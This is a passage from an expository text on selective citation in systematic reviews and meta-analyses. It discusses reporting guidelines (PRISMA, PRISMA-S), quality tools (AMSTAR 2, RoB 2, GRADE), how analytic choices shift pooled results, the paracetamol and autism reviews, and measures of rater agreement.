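A decade after the medical reviews that Mulrow surveyed, reporting was only slightly better. Page and Moher (2017) report in *Evaluations of the uptake and impact of the Preferred Reporting Items* that fewer than a quarter of the reviews published in 1996 described how they identified, evaluated or combined the evidence. In 1999 an international group of 30 researchers, clinicians and editors responded with QUOROM (Quality of Reporting of Meta-analyses), a guideline for meta-analyses of randomised trials.

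An audit of published reviews later found continuing shortcomings, and a group met in 2005 to update QUOROM. The update, published in 2009 as PRISMA, had 27 items and covered systematic reviews as well as meta-analyses. It still let reviewers leave out a good deal. For example, they had to give the full search for only one database, and they could report how many studies they had excluded without naming any.

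Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, closed several of these gaps. (Mulrow is one of the authors.) The changes that matter most for selective citation are these:

| Topic | PRISMA 2009 | PRISMA 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Full search for at least one database | Full searches for every database, register and website |
| Excluded studies | Numbers and reasons | Also a citation for each study that might appear eligible |
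| Screening | Method of selecting studies | Also how many people screened each record, whether they worked independently, and any software used |
| Choice of results | Outcomes sought | Also how reviewers chose among several results for one outcome |
| Protocol | Whether one exists | Also every change, with an explanation |

### Items that can expose selective citation

Reviewers must give their eligibility criteria in enough detail for a reader to check their decisions. Page, Moher and colleagues (2021), in *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, warn against excluding a study for having "no relevant outcome data", because the phrase is ambiguous. Suppose a trial of text-message reminders reports only patients' satisfaction. The investigators may never have measured attendance, or they may have measured it, found no difference and left it out. In the second case, a null result is missing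 from the trial's report, and the reviewers should make that clear.

Review authors must also name the studies that came close to inclusion. The explanation paper's example is a review of balloon treatments for arteries that had narrowed again inside a stent. The review lists seven excluded studies, with a reason for each. One covered arteries without stents, and another compared its patients with a group treated in the past. A reader who disagrees with either decision can look up the study and see what it found.

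PRISMA requires reviewers to report each included study's result for every outcome, so that readers can repeat the meta-analysis with or without a disputed trial. Reviewers must also report every analysis they planned. Page and colleagues cite studies of selective reporting in which 11% to 22% of reviews gave no result for at least one planned outcome.

For each change to the protocol, reviewers should report what they changed, why, and at what stage. The stage matters most because readers need it to judge whether the reviewers could already have seen the results. In the explanation paper's model example, the reviewers promoted one outcome to primary and demoted another, but the quoted passage gives neither the reason nor the stage. If the people who wrote the guideline can overlook this, busy peer reviewers probably will too.

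### What a flow diagram shows

A PRISMA flow diagram counts the records at each stage, from the search to the final list of studies. The search in the invented dental review returned 200 records and found four of the five eligible trials. Its diagram might contain these numbers:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Records from the search | 200 |
| Duplicates | −50 |
| Records screened by title and abstract | 150 |
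| Rejected at screening | −138 |
| Reports sought in full | 12 |
| Unobtainable | −1 |
| Reports read in full | 11 |
| Rejected after reading (3 not randomised, 2 used phone calls, 2 not about dentistry) | −7 |
| Trials included | 4 |

Suppose the reviewers want to exclude trial D because the pooled benefit is statistically significant only without it. If they reject it after reading it in full, the diagram will show eight rejections and three included trials. Under the 2009 rules, a reader would have seen only one more exclusion, with a reason such as "message sent too early". PRISMA 2020 requires the reviewers to cite the trial, so anyone can put it back and repeat the calculation.

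They could instead include trial D in the review but leave it out of the meta-analysis. This is also easy to spot, since the diagram would show four trials and the analysis three.

But if a screener rejects trial D on its title and abstract, the diagram will show 139 rejections at that stage, 11 reports sought, 10 read and three trials included, and the numbers will still add up. Reviewers don't have to name the records they reject at screening or give reasons, so a reader would have to rerun the search and screen 150 records to find the missing trial. The explanation paper suggests that reviewers could publish a list of every record with their decision on it, but they can satisfy the relevant item by reporting that no such list is available.

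Most rejections happen at this stage, when reviewers screen titles and abstracts. In a real review that Page and colleagues use as an example, the search returned 1,333 records. After removing duplicates, the reviewers screened 1,092, read 34 in full and included six. They rejected 1,058 records on the title or abstract and 28 after reading the full text, so about 97% of the rejections needed no individual explanation. Explaining them all would be tedious, and most were presumably irrelevant. The main protection at this stage is having a second person screen the records independently, and readers have to trust the reviewers' statement that this happened.

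The diagram also can't reveal a study that the search never returned, like the fifth dental trial. To find such an omission, a reader has to examine the search itself.

### PRISMA-S and the search

In *PRISMA-S*, Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021) suspected that authors using the 2009 PRISMA checklist may have marked a search item as done after meeting only part of it, since each item combined several requirements. Existing guidance was also inconsistent. An earlier comparison of 11 tools for reporting searches had found only one item common to all of them. Rethlefsen's group collected 405 possible items from 61 sources, surveyed experts about them, and reduced the list to 16.

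Seven of the 16 items cover where the reviewers looked: each database and its search platform, several databases searched at once, study registers, websites and other sources they browsed, citation searching, people they contacted, and any other method. Six cover the searches themselves. Reviewers should copy and paste each search exactly as they ran it, justify any limits, cite any search filters and earlier searches they reused, explain how they updated the search, and give the date of the last search. The other three cover peer review of the search, the number of records from each source, and the removal of duplicates.

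Reviewers can hide selection most easily in the limits they set on a search. If the dental reviewers search only for papers from 2015 onwards, they may exclude an inconvenient older trial before screening, and it will never appear in the flow diagram. PRISMA-S allows this restriction but requires the reviewers to disclose it and give a reason, which readers can judge. Reporting the number of records from each database also lets anyone who reruns a search check whether they get about the same number.

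Documenting a search well takes skill. A librarian helps, but in research that Rethlefsen and colleagues cite, reviews with a librarian among the authors had reproducible searches only 64% of the time. Other researchers mostly failed to reproduce the searches from November 2021, but that is not a fair test of PRISMA-S, which was then less than a year old. Many of those teams had probably searched before it appeared.

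### Are reports more complete?

By July 2017, papers had cited the PRISMA checklist more than 19,000 times. To learn whether reviewers were also following it, Page and Moher found 57 studies that had checked a total of 6,487 reviews against the 2009 checklist. Of these reviews, 2,382 had appeared in 2010 or later, after PRISMA was available.

In the later group, more than 80% of reviews met 12 of the 27 items. Some of these are easy, such as calling the paper a systematic review in its title, but they also include eligibility criteria, study selection and the results of individual studies. Nine items were met by less than two-thirds of reviews. One of the nine was the full search for a single database, and only 21% of reviews met the item on whether a protocol existed. Reviewers were therefore least likely to report two of the things that readers most need to check for selection. (Many teams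 that omitted the protocol item may simply have had no protocol. PRISMA 2020 tells such teams to state that they didn't prepare one.)

The later reviews did better than the whole set on nearly every item, but that doesn't show that PRISMA was responsible. Most of the 57 studies pooled reviews from before and after 2009, which ruled out a proper before-and-after comparison. Reporting might also have improved without PRISMA, as journals began to accept online appendices and more reviewers had training.

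Eight studies looked at whether reviews were more complete in journals that endorse PRISMA. In six, endorsement meant only that the journal recommended PRISMA in its instructions to authors, which many authors don't read. The other two examined journals that made authors submit a completed checklist. None of the eight was a prospective controlled study, and Page and Moher point out that nobody could market a drug on so little evidence. Page and colleagues cite four observational studies as evidence that using PRISMA is associated with more complete reporting. One of these compared reporting before and after a surgical journal made reporting guidelines compulsory. As with registration, the association may exist only because more careful teams are more likely to use PRISMA.

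A randomised trial has since tested a stronger measure, inviting a librarian or information specialist to join the peer review. *Improving peer review of systematic reviews and related review types* (2025) describes how *The BMJ*, *BMJ Open* and *BMJ Medicine* randomised 400 manuscripts to ordinary peer review with or without this invitation. The investigators then checked the first revised version of each manuscript against four PRISMA-S items. The share of adequately reported searches was 4.4 percentage points higher in the librarian group (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 10.7). The risk of bias in the searches hardly differed (0.5 points, interval −13.7 to 14.6).

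The librarians may still have had an effect, because editors rejected 98 manuscripts in their group and 70 in the other. If the extra rejections removed the worst searches, the remaining manuscripts should have looked better even if no author had improved anything, which makes the small difference in reporting more disappointing. But only 166 of the 400 manuscripts had come back revised when the investigators assessed them, and some librarians may have declined the invitation. The trial also tested expert advice rather than enforcement, and an editor who refuses to publish a review until every search is in the appendix might get a better result. By the time of PRISMA 2020, however, researchers had evaluated only 11 of 31 proposed methods for improving adherence to reporting guidelines of all kinds, mostly in weak observational studies.

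A statement that a review "followed PRISMA" is weak evidence that it reports the required items. Reviews that mentioned the 2009 version reported their searches only slightly better than other reviews did, and the difference could have been due to chance. The completed checklist is more useful because authors have to enter where in the paper they report each item. Readers can then check whether the search or the list of exclusions is there.

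### Good reports of bad reviews

A review that meets every PRISMA item may still be badly done, because PRISMA covers what reviewers report. Page and colleagues state that nobody should use it to judge how well a review was conducted. For that, they refer readers to other tools, including AMSTAR 2, which Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017) designed for reviews of health care treatments.

AMSTAR 2 has 16 questions. Seven of them concern what its designers consider critical: a protocol registered in advance, an adequate search, justified exclusions, an assessment of each study's risk of bias, appropriate statistical methods, attention to risk of bias when interpreting the results, and a check for publication bias. The two tools can give opposite verdicts on the same work. Suppose the dental reviewers had taken several short cuts and disclosed them all:

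| What the reviewers report | PRISMA 2020 | AMSTAR 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not register the review or prepare a protocol." | Met | Critical flaw |
| "We searched only MEDLINE", with the full search attached | Met | Critical flaw |
| "One of us screened all the records." | Met | Lesser weakness |
| A list of excluded studies with reasons | Met | Met |

For their review of PRISMA, Page and Moher searched only MEDLINE, for papers with PRISMA in the title or abstract. One author did all the screening, and they didn't register their methods. They disclosed all of this and put their data online. AMSTAR 2 isn't meant for reviews of reporting guidelines, but a treatment review done the same way would rate poorly on it.

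AMSTAR 2 rates confidence in a review by the seriousness of its weaknesses, not by adding up the answers. A review with at most one lesser weakness is rated high, and one with several is rated moderate. A single critical flaw lowers the rating to low, and two or more lower it to critically low, meaning that readers should not rely on the review for an accurate and comprehensive summary. A good title and a funding statement therefore cannot make up for a poor search. Raters agree fairly well. When three pairs applied the tool to 54 reviews, 46 of 50 agreement scores were moderate or better after allowing for chance.

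However, the ratings are so strict that a team could search thoroughly, get the right answer, and still receive the lowest rating because it had not registered a protocol or listed its exclusions. As with the reviews on diet and depression, a low rating shows that a review lacked safeguards, but its conclusion may still be sound.

AMSTAR 2 also depends on what the reviewers chose to report. If they don't mention a second screener, Shea and colleagues tell raters to assume there wasn't one, so a careful team loses credit for a poor report, while a team can gain credit by falsely claiming to have had two screeners. In 2023, *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews* said that reviews had probably become more rigorous since AMSTAR 2 appeared, but that no known study had shown this.

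## Why do reviews of the same question reach different conclusions?

Two teams can run the same search, report every step as PRISMA requires, and still disagree, because many decisions remain after the search. Reviewers choose which studies to pool, which outcome and time point to take from each, which statistical model to use, how to handle outliers and how to word the conclusion. They also have to rate how much to trust each study, and they often disagree about that.

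Suppose four trials have tested a relaxation course for anxiety. The investigators used different questionnaires, so the reviewers convert each effect to a standardised mean difference. This is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. A positive number favours the course.

| Trial | Effect | Standard error | Weight (1/SE²) |
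|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 44 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 25 |

One team pools all four trials. Another leaves out trial 1 because it recruited hospital patients, and a third leaves out trial 3 because its participants took the course online. Either exclusion would look reasonable in a protocol.

| Trials pooled | Simple weighted average (95% interval) | Random-effects model (95% interval) |
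|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.32) | 0.26 (0.02 to 0.51) |
| Without trial 1 | 0.14 (−0.01 to 0.29) | 0.20 (−0.06 to 0.45) |
| Without trial 3 | 0.38 (0.18 to 0.58) | 0.38 (0.18 to 0.58) |

The team that drops trial 1 finds no significant benefit, while the team that drops trial 3 finds a benefit twice as large as the first team's.

The choice of statistical model also affects the result. A random-effects analysis increases each trial's variance by an estimate of how much the true effect varies between trials, which makes the weights more equal. Trial 3's share of the weight falls from 51% to 33%, and the pooled effect of all four trials rises from 0.18 to 0.26. A rule for removing outliers wouldn't resolve the disagreement either. It would exclude Trial 3, which lies 2.6 standard errors from the pooled result of the other three, but Trial 3 is the largest trial and the only one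 that found no effect.

### Several results from one trial

Readers can see from the list of exclusions that a team dropped a trial after reading it, but it is harder to see which of a trial's results the team used. In *Multiplicity of data in trial reports and the reliability of meta-analyses*, Tendal, Nüesch and colleagues (2011) took 19 Cochrane meta-analyses, covering 83 trials, and extracted every result that fitted each review's protocol. Of the trials, 35% measured the outcome on several scales, 36% reported it at several time points, and 29% had several treatment or control groups. No protocol specified which scale to prefer, and only one was specific enough about timing to leave no choice of time point.

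The researchers then ran each meta-analysis 10,000 times, randomly picking one eligible result per trial each time. In the 18 meta-analyses where at least one trial had more than one eligible result, the median gap between the smallest and largest pooled effects was 0.40 standard deviations, about twice the effect of the relaxation course. In one set of drug trials for anxiety, changing only the time points changed the result from a large benefit (−0.76, where negative numbers mean less anxiety) to practically none (0.05).

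This shows only how far reviewers could move a result. The published effect was more favourable than the median random pick in 12 of the 19 meta-analyses, which could easily be due to chance. Reviewers in some fields also follow unwritten conventions, such as preferring a well-known depression scale, which would narrow the range of possible results.

*Cherry-picking by trialists and meta-analysts can drive conclusions about intervention efficacy* (Mayo-Wilson, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that reviews of the same trials can reach different conclusions depending on which result they take from each trial. The researchers collected 21 trials of gabapentin for nerve pain and seven of quetiapine for depression in bipolar disorder, using journal articles, the companies' detailed study reports and, where they could get them, data on individual patients. One gabapentin trial had 68 different usable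 results for pain intensity. Without leaving out any trials, the researchers could choose one result from each so that gabapentin's pooled effect was a clear benefit, −0.45 (95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.27), or no clear benefit, −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.12). For quetiapine they could move the pooled effect from −0.55 to −0.26.

In *Caveat emptor*, Li, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues (2018) found eight instruments for measuring pain intensity at about eight weeks, two ways of expressing each patient's result and 39 ways of summarising a group, which together yielded 119 definitions of the outcome. Different ways of choosing whom to analyse and of filling in missing data brought the total to 287 results. A meta-analysis takes one result from each trial, so the number of possible meta-analyses multiplies across trials. Only four results in each of 21 trials would allow 4²¹, or about 4.4 trillion,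 meta-analyses. Li and colleagues put the actual number at 34 trillion.

Most reviewers never see all of a trial's results. In his slides *Cherry picking results*, Mayo-Wilson counts 1,230 results for four outcomes in the gabapentin trials, of which 305 were public. Reviewers who see only the public results have fewer to pick from, but only because someone else has already decided which results to publish.

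### Comparing two drugs in 9,216 ways

Nalmefene and naltrexone are similar drugs for people with alcohol problems. No trial had compared them directly, so reviewers had to compare each drug's advantage over placebo. A meta-analysis funded by nalmefene's manufacturer, Lundbeck, compared subgroups from the nalmefene trials with all the patients in the naltrexone trials and found nalmefene better. A French team found no significant difference.

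Members of that French team then tested how much such choices matter. *Vibration of effects from diverse inclusion/exclusion criteria and analytical choices* (Palpacuer, Hammas and colleagues, 2019) listed 12 decisions. Ten, such as whether to include unpublished trials or trials shorter than 12 weeks, had two options. The other two, the dose and the type of outcome, had three each. That makes 2¹⁰ × 3² = 9,216 meta-analyses, drawn from nine nalmefene trials and 51 naltrexone trials.

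Of 9,216 analyses comparing nalmefene with naltrexone, nalmefene was significantly better in 425 and naltrexone in 616. The other 8,175 (89%) showed no significant difference, and Palpacuer and colleagues doubt that there is a real one. A manufacturer of either drug could have found hundreds of analyses favouring its product.

The team chose decisions it considered easy to manipulate, and it had an earlier conclusion of its own to defend. Some of the combinations are also hard to justify statistically, though removing the most doubtful ones hardly changed the spread. But the same 9,216 combinations gave much more consistent results when comparing nalmefene with placebo. None favoured placebo, and nalmefene was significantly better in 67%. The nalmefene trials were similar to one another, while investigators had tested naltrexone in very different settings. Reviewers' choices are therefore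 most likely to reverse a conclusion when the real difference is small and the trials vary a lot.

### Repeating whole reviews

Palpacuer's team worked out what reviewers could have done differently. Another approach is to give new people a finished review's question and methods and see whether they get the same answer. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten reviews published in November 2020. Two experienced reviewers received the articles that the original teams had read in full, but not the reviews' results. They decided which studies qualified, extracted the data and recalculated the first meta-analysis in each review.

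Eight of the ten meta-analyses failed to replicate fully, meaning that the pooled effect or the width of its confidence interval differed from the original by more than 10%. This is a strict test, since an effect of 0.34 instead of 0.30 would fail it. Only one result changed direction or gained or lost statistical significance. The researchers then saw the original results, traced the causes of the disagreements and corrected their own mistakes. Five meta-analyses still failed the 10% test, but none differed from the original in direction or statistical significance.

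The remaining differences came mainly from vague eligibility criteria, missing rules for choosing among a study's results, and errors by the original reviewers. The sample was only ten reviews, so the 95% confidence interval for the share with a meaningful change is wide, from 0 to 28%. Two of the ten results changed direction or significance when the team handled some uncertain data differently.

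An earlier replication by Ford and others, which Hamilton and colleagues summarise, was less reassuring. It covered 16 meta-analyses, from eight reviews, of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Six of the reviews had missed a total of 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35 others. Correcting these mistakes and 80 data errors changed the statistical significance of four of the 16 results.

Hamilton's findings don't contradict Palpacuer's, because the replicators followed the original teams' eligibility criteria. The study tested whether competent people get similar answers from the same criteria, but not whether they would have written the same criteria themselves.

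### Interests and wording

Reviewers' interests can also affect their conclusions, as they seem to have done in the industry-supported drug reviews that Gøtzsche and his colleagues compared with Cochrane's. Uttley and Montgomery cite a study of 185 antidepressant meta-analyses, 79% of which had some link to the drug industry. Those with an author employed by the drug's manufacturer were 22 times less likely than the others to contain negative statements about the drug. Even if companies prefer to review their better drugs, that would hardly explain so large a difference.

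Reviewers can also have interests that don't involve a sponsor. In reviews of psychological therapies, authors often included their own trials, and in 15 of 95 reviews they did not disclose their allegiance to a therapy. Someone who has practised a therapy for 20 years may care more about its reputation than a consultant does about a fee, yet a standard disclosure form mainly covers recent payments.

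Even without such interests, reviewers and their readers can understand the same conclusion differently. In *Reviewing the reviews* (2001), methodologists sorted 160 Cochrane reviews into categories such as "positive effect" and "insufficient evidence", with two people reading each review. The reviewers sorted their own reviews by the conclusion they had intended. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the methodologists agreed with each other at 0.68 and 0.72, but with the reviewers at only 0.32.

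The authors tended to be more optimistic than the readers. Readers put 20% of the reviews under "evidence of no effect". The authors put at most 12% there, since their three most common choices were other categories and made up 88% of the reviews. These reviews date from 1998, and Cochrane's reporting rules have since become stricter. But authors may still not notice when their wording conveys something other than what they meant, because they already know what they meant.

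### Paracetamol in pregnancy and autism

On 22 September 2025 the US government announced that it would change the label on paracetamol (also called acetaminophen or Tylenol) to warn of a possible link with autism, and advised pregnant women to avoid the drug. Untreated fever in pregnancy can also harm a baby, so both a false warning and false reassurance could do harm.

Reviewers drew different conclusions from much the same research on paracetamol use in pregnancy and autism. *Maternal paracetamol (acetaminophen) use during pregnancy and risk of autism spectrum disorder* (Sheikh, Allotey and colleagues, 2025) examined nine earlier systematic reviews and found the evidence "insufficient to definitively link" the drug to autism. Two months later, a review of 43 studies found no evidence that it raised the risk, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *'No evidence' that paracetamol use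 during pregnancy causes autism*. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder* (Oliveira, Lemos and colleagues, May 2026) pooled eight studies and reported a "consistent, albeit modest, association".

Reviewers disagree largely because they take different results from one Swedish study, which supplied 97% of the children in Oliveira's analysis. Among nearly 2.5 million children, those whose mothers had used paracetamol during pregnancy were slightly more likely to be diagnosed with autism. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly diagnoses accumulate in two groups, was 1.05 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.08). But women take paracetamol for pain, fever or illness, and those conditions, or genes associated with them, may affect the child. The investigators therefore also compared siblings whose mother had taken the drug in one pregnancy but not in another,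 and found a hazard ratio of 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04).

Oliveira and colleagues report both figures and warn about family factors, but they did not pool the sibling result. Their pooled odds ratio for autism diagnoses and symptoms together is 1.18 (1.15 to 1.21). The interval could be that narrow only if the Swedish study carried most of the weight, so a pooled ratio this far above that study's 1.05 is odd. They most likely pooled raw counts of children instead of the ratio the Swedish investigators had calculated. Their methods section gives no rule for choosing between a study's estimates.

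They also chose to combine diagnoses with symptoms, partly because an earlier review had done so and partly to have enough studies to test for publication bias. The result for symptoms alone was not significant (1.16, 0.94 to 1.43).

Counting studies can also make the link look stronger. Oliveira and colleagues cite a review in which most of 46 studies reported harmful associations, but if most of those studies share the same flaw, their agreement is weak evidence. The nine reviews that Sheikh's team examined also overlapped heavily. Most reported a possible or strong association, although seven urged caution, according to epocrates' *Evidence remains weak for link between maternal acetaminophen use and autism, ADHD* (2025). Sheikh's team rated confidence in seven of the nine reviews as critically low and in the other two as low.

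Sibling comparisons also have weaknesses. Only 7.5% of the Swedish children counted as exposed, although common estimates are that more than half of pregnant women take paracetamol. Many mothers of "unexposed" children had probably taken it without a record, which would hide part of any real effect. The Swedish result is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a very small one.

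The finding of no association in sibling comparisons no longer depends on one country. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* (Ben Saad, Barki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese study of more than 200,000 children that also found no association when it compared siblings. *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, 2026) reports another sibling study with the same result. *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link* (Dolan, 2026) describes a further review, which found that the apparent risks shrink once reviewers set aside the weaker studies.

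The reviews contradict each other less than they seem to. Oliveira's team mainly measured whether exposed children receive more diagnoses, and found that they receive slightly more. The other teams put more weight on whether paracetamol is the cause, and the sibling studies suggest it is not. Ben Saad and colleagues, who openly take a side, accuse the White House of selective citation because its fact sheet cited studies that found an association and played down the sibling studies.

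Summaries of the reassuring reviews also dropped some of their caution. Sheikh's team had called the evidence insufficient, but CIDRAP reported in *Tylenol use in pregnancy not tied to autism, ADHD, review shows* that the review "shows no link". The press release for the January review, *Taking paracetamol during pregnancy does not increase risk of autism* (2026), makes a firmer claim in its title than in its first sentence, which says only that there is no evidence of an increase.

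### Proposed remedies

Palpacuer and colleagues want reviewers to show how much their choices matter by analysing the data under many reasonable combinations of choices and reporting the full range of results, an approach also known as multiverse analysis. The six results for the relaxation course are a very small example, and readers learn more from seeing all of them than from any one. All six favour the course, four are statistically significant, and the significance disappears only when trial 1 is left out.

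Someone still has to decide which choices are reasonable. Running every possible subset is infeasible, since 60 trials have 2⁶⁰ subsets, more than a quintillion. The share of analyses that support a conclusion also isn't the probability that the conclusion is right. An analyst who ran 900 analyses of paracetamol using ordinary comparisons and 100 using sibling comparisons would probably find that most showed a link. That majority would reflect the mix of analyses, and all 900 could share the same bias.

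Sharing data would let critics test a review's choices. Hamilton and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 1% of reviewers make their data public unless someone requires it. A requirement would also have to cover more than the result reviewers used from each trial. With only those results, a critic can change the model or remove a trial but can't switch to another time point. Tendal and colleagues would rather limit the choices beforehand, with protocols that name the time points and rank the scales by preference. They admit there is seldom good evidence for such a ranking.

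Independent teams can catch errors and vague rules, as Hamilton's replicators did, but repeating a review takes a lot of skilled work. Palpacuer and colleagues suggest having outsiders examine the protocol before the review begins, though those outsiders may know the published results as well as the reviewers do. The only complete protection against choosing studies by their results is a prospective meta-analysis, in which reviewers select the trials before any of them has reported. But the answer takes as long as the trials do, and the method can't be used on studies already published.

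## Can reviewers agree on how trustworthy the evidence is?

Reviewers who include every relevant study still have to decide how much to trust each one. A badly run trial should count less than a good one, but judging which trials are badly run can bring selective citation back. In the invented dental review, reviewers could call trial D unreliable and leave it out of the main analysis. They would then find a significant benefit, just as if they had excluded the trial with an eligibility criterion, even though all four trials appear in the review.

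For randomised trials, most reviewers use a tool that Cochrane introduced in 2008 and revised in 2019 as RoB 2. The tool's risk-of-bias ratings can directly affect a review's answer. In *RoB 2*, Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019) recommend using the ratings as the main way to separate stronger from weaker evidence, and showing pooled results separately for each level of risk.

### Rating one result from one trial

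Reviewers apply RoB 2 to a single result, such as attendance after one month, because a flaw may distort one outcome but not another. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) sets out five domains that reviewers must cover.

*The randomisation process.* Randomisation fails if staff can predict which group the next patient will join. A receptionist who knows that the next patient will get no reminder might delay enrolling a forgetful patient until the next place is in the reminder group. In some trials, staff have discovered the next assignment by opening unsealed envelopes or holding envelopes up to a bright light. Reviewers check that the order was random and that staff couldn't see it in advance.

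Reviewers check for *deviations from the intended treatment*, which may occur because people know they are in a trial. For example, the receptionist might telephone the patients who aren't getting messages. Reviewers also check that the investigators analysed all patients in their original groups. Dropping those who never opened a message would leave the better organised patients in the reminder group.

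*Missing outcome data.* Missing results cause bias when the missing patients differ from the rest, so no percentage of missing data is always safe. In an example from Higgins and colleagues, investigators know what happened to 900 of 1,000 treated patients, and 18 of those 900 (2%) died. If 20 of the other 100 also died, the true death rate is 3.8%, nearly twice as high.

*Measurement of the outcome.* Investigators may look harder for an outcome in one group. If a drug causes headaches, the patients taking it will have more brain scans, and doctors will find more symptomless tumours even if the drug causes none. Reviewers also ask whether the people judging the outcome knew who had received the treatment. That knowledge matters more when the outcome is pain than when it is death.

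*Selection of the reported result.* Reviewers ask whether the investigators picked this result from several after seeing the data. Ideally, reviewers check the result against an earlier plan. This domain covers only reported results, so reviewers have to deal separately with outcomes that the investigators measured but left out.

For each domain, reviewers answer mostly factual questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and quote the trial's documents where they can. An algorithm converts the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall rating is usually the worst of the five domain ratings, though "some concerns" in several domains can make it high risk. Reviewers can override the algorithm if they explain why. They rely on what the investigators wrote, so a competently fabricated trial can be rated low risk.

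Studies without randomisation need a different tool, ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies of Interventions), because the groups usually differ from the start. For example, patients who sign up for reminders may be better organised than those who don't, and would miss fewer appointments anyway. *Inter-rater reliability and concurrent validity of ROBINS-I*, a plan for testing the tool, lists seven domains. Three are confounding (differences between the groups that also affect the outcome), the selection of participants, and the classification of who received what, and the other four closely match the last four in RoB 2. The possible ratings are low, moderate, serious and critical. Sterne, Mathur and colleagues (2025) published a second version of the form in *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies*.

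### Rating all the evidence together

Readers also need to know how far to trust the pooled result. Most reviewers in health care use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. More than 65 organisations have adopted GRADE, according to *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*.

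Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons, usually by one level each: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence (such as trials of different patients or of a substitute outcome), imprecision and publication bias. They can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the likely confounders would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

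For the dental reminders, the pooled odds ratio was 0.81 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.07. Suppose trials C and D were at low risk of bias and the two small ones at high risk. The rating could go like this:

| Step | The evidence | Certainty so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Four randomised trials | High |
| Risk of bias | The two sound trials carry 84% of the weight | High |
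| Inconsistency | Odds ratios range from 0.37 to 1.00 | High or moderate |
| Indirectness | All four trials measured missed dental appointments | High or moderate |
| Imprecision | The interval runs from a large benefit to slight harm | Moderate or low |
| Publication bias | No sign of unpublished trials | Moderate or low |

The doubt is about inconsistency, which reviewers often measure with I², the estimated share of the variation between results that goes beyond chance. To calculate it, they square each trial's distance from the pooled logarithm, multiply the result by the trial's weight and add the four products, which gives 4.99. Chance alone would produce about 3 (one less than the number of trials), so I² = (4.99 − 3) ÷ 4.99, or 40%. In *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012), the raters generally called results inconsistent above 50% and consistent below 20%.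 At 40%, one careful reviewer might lower the rating to low certainty and another might leave it at moderate.

"Low certainty" means the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate, according to the standard definitions quoted in *The Effectiveness of Therapeutic Exercise Interventions With Virtual Reality*, a review of stroke rehabilitation. It doesn't mean the treatment fails or the trials were badly run, since four flawless trials with few patients could get the same rating. It also doesn't mean doctors should avoid the treatment, because guideline panels make recommendations in a separate process that weighs the evidence on all the important outcomes, as *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews* explains.

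### Two ways to measure agreement

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 studies, and each rates 80 as low risk and 20 as high risk.

| | Rater 2: low | Rater 2: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: low | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| Rater 1: high | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 74 studies, which sounds good, but two people who rated 80% of studies as low risk at random would also agree fairly often. Statisticians therefore correct for chance:

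agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For Cohen's kappa, the most common version, chance agreement is the probability that both raters say "low" at random plus the probability that both say "high", or 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.19. Gwet's AC1 has the same formula, but with chance agreement estimated as 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which gives (0.74 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32), or 0.62.

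So agreement on the same ratings looks poor by one statistic and respectable by the other. Kappa is low here because the raters agreed on only seven of the 33 studies that at least one of them rated as high risk. Kappa is the more informative figure for a reader who wants to know which studies to distrust.

If each rater had called half the studies low risk and they had still agreed on 74, both statistics would be 0.48. According to *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews*, AC1 is typically 0.10 to 0.20 higher than kappa. The gap in the original example is larger because the ratings are lopsided. Agreement figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same statistic, and even then the mix of good and bad studies affects kappa. Comparison is also harder because kappa has variants, such as Fleiss' kappa, which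 handles more than two raters, and weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

### How well raters agree

In *Testing the Risk of Bias tool showed low reliability between individual reviewers*, Hartling, Hamm and colleagues (2013) reported that two reviewers who rated 154 trials with the older Cochrane tool agreed well only on whether the allocation sequence was random (kappa 0.79). Their kappas on the other domains ranged from 0.24 to 0.37. For 30 of the trials, pairs of reviewers at four centres each settled on a joint rating. Agreement between the pairs was even lower, with kappas of 0.05 to 0.09 on several domains. The reviewers mostly disagreed about what the information meant, not about what the trial report contained. For example, all four pairs read that the patients in one trial knew their treatment but the people assessing the outcome did not. Two pairs rated the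 risk of bias as low, one as unclear and one as high.

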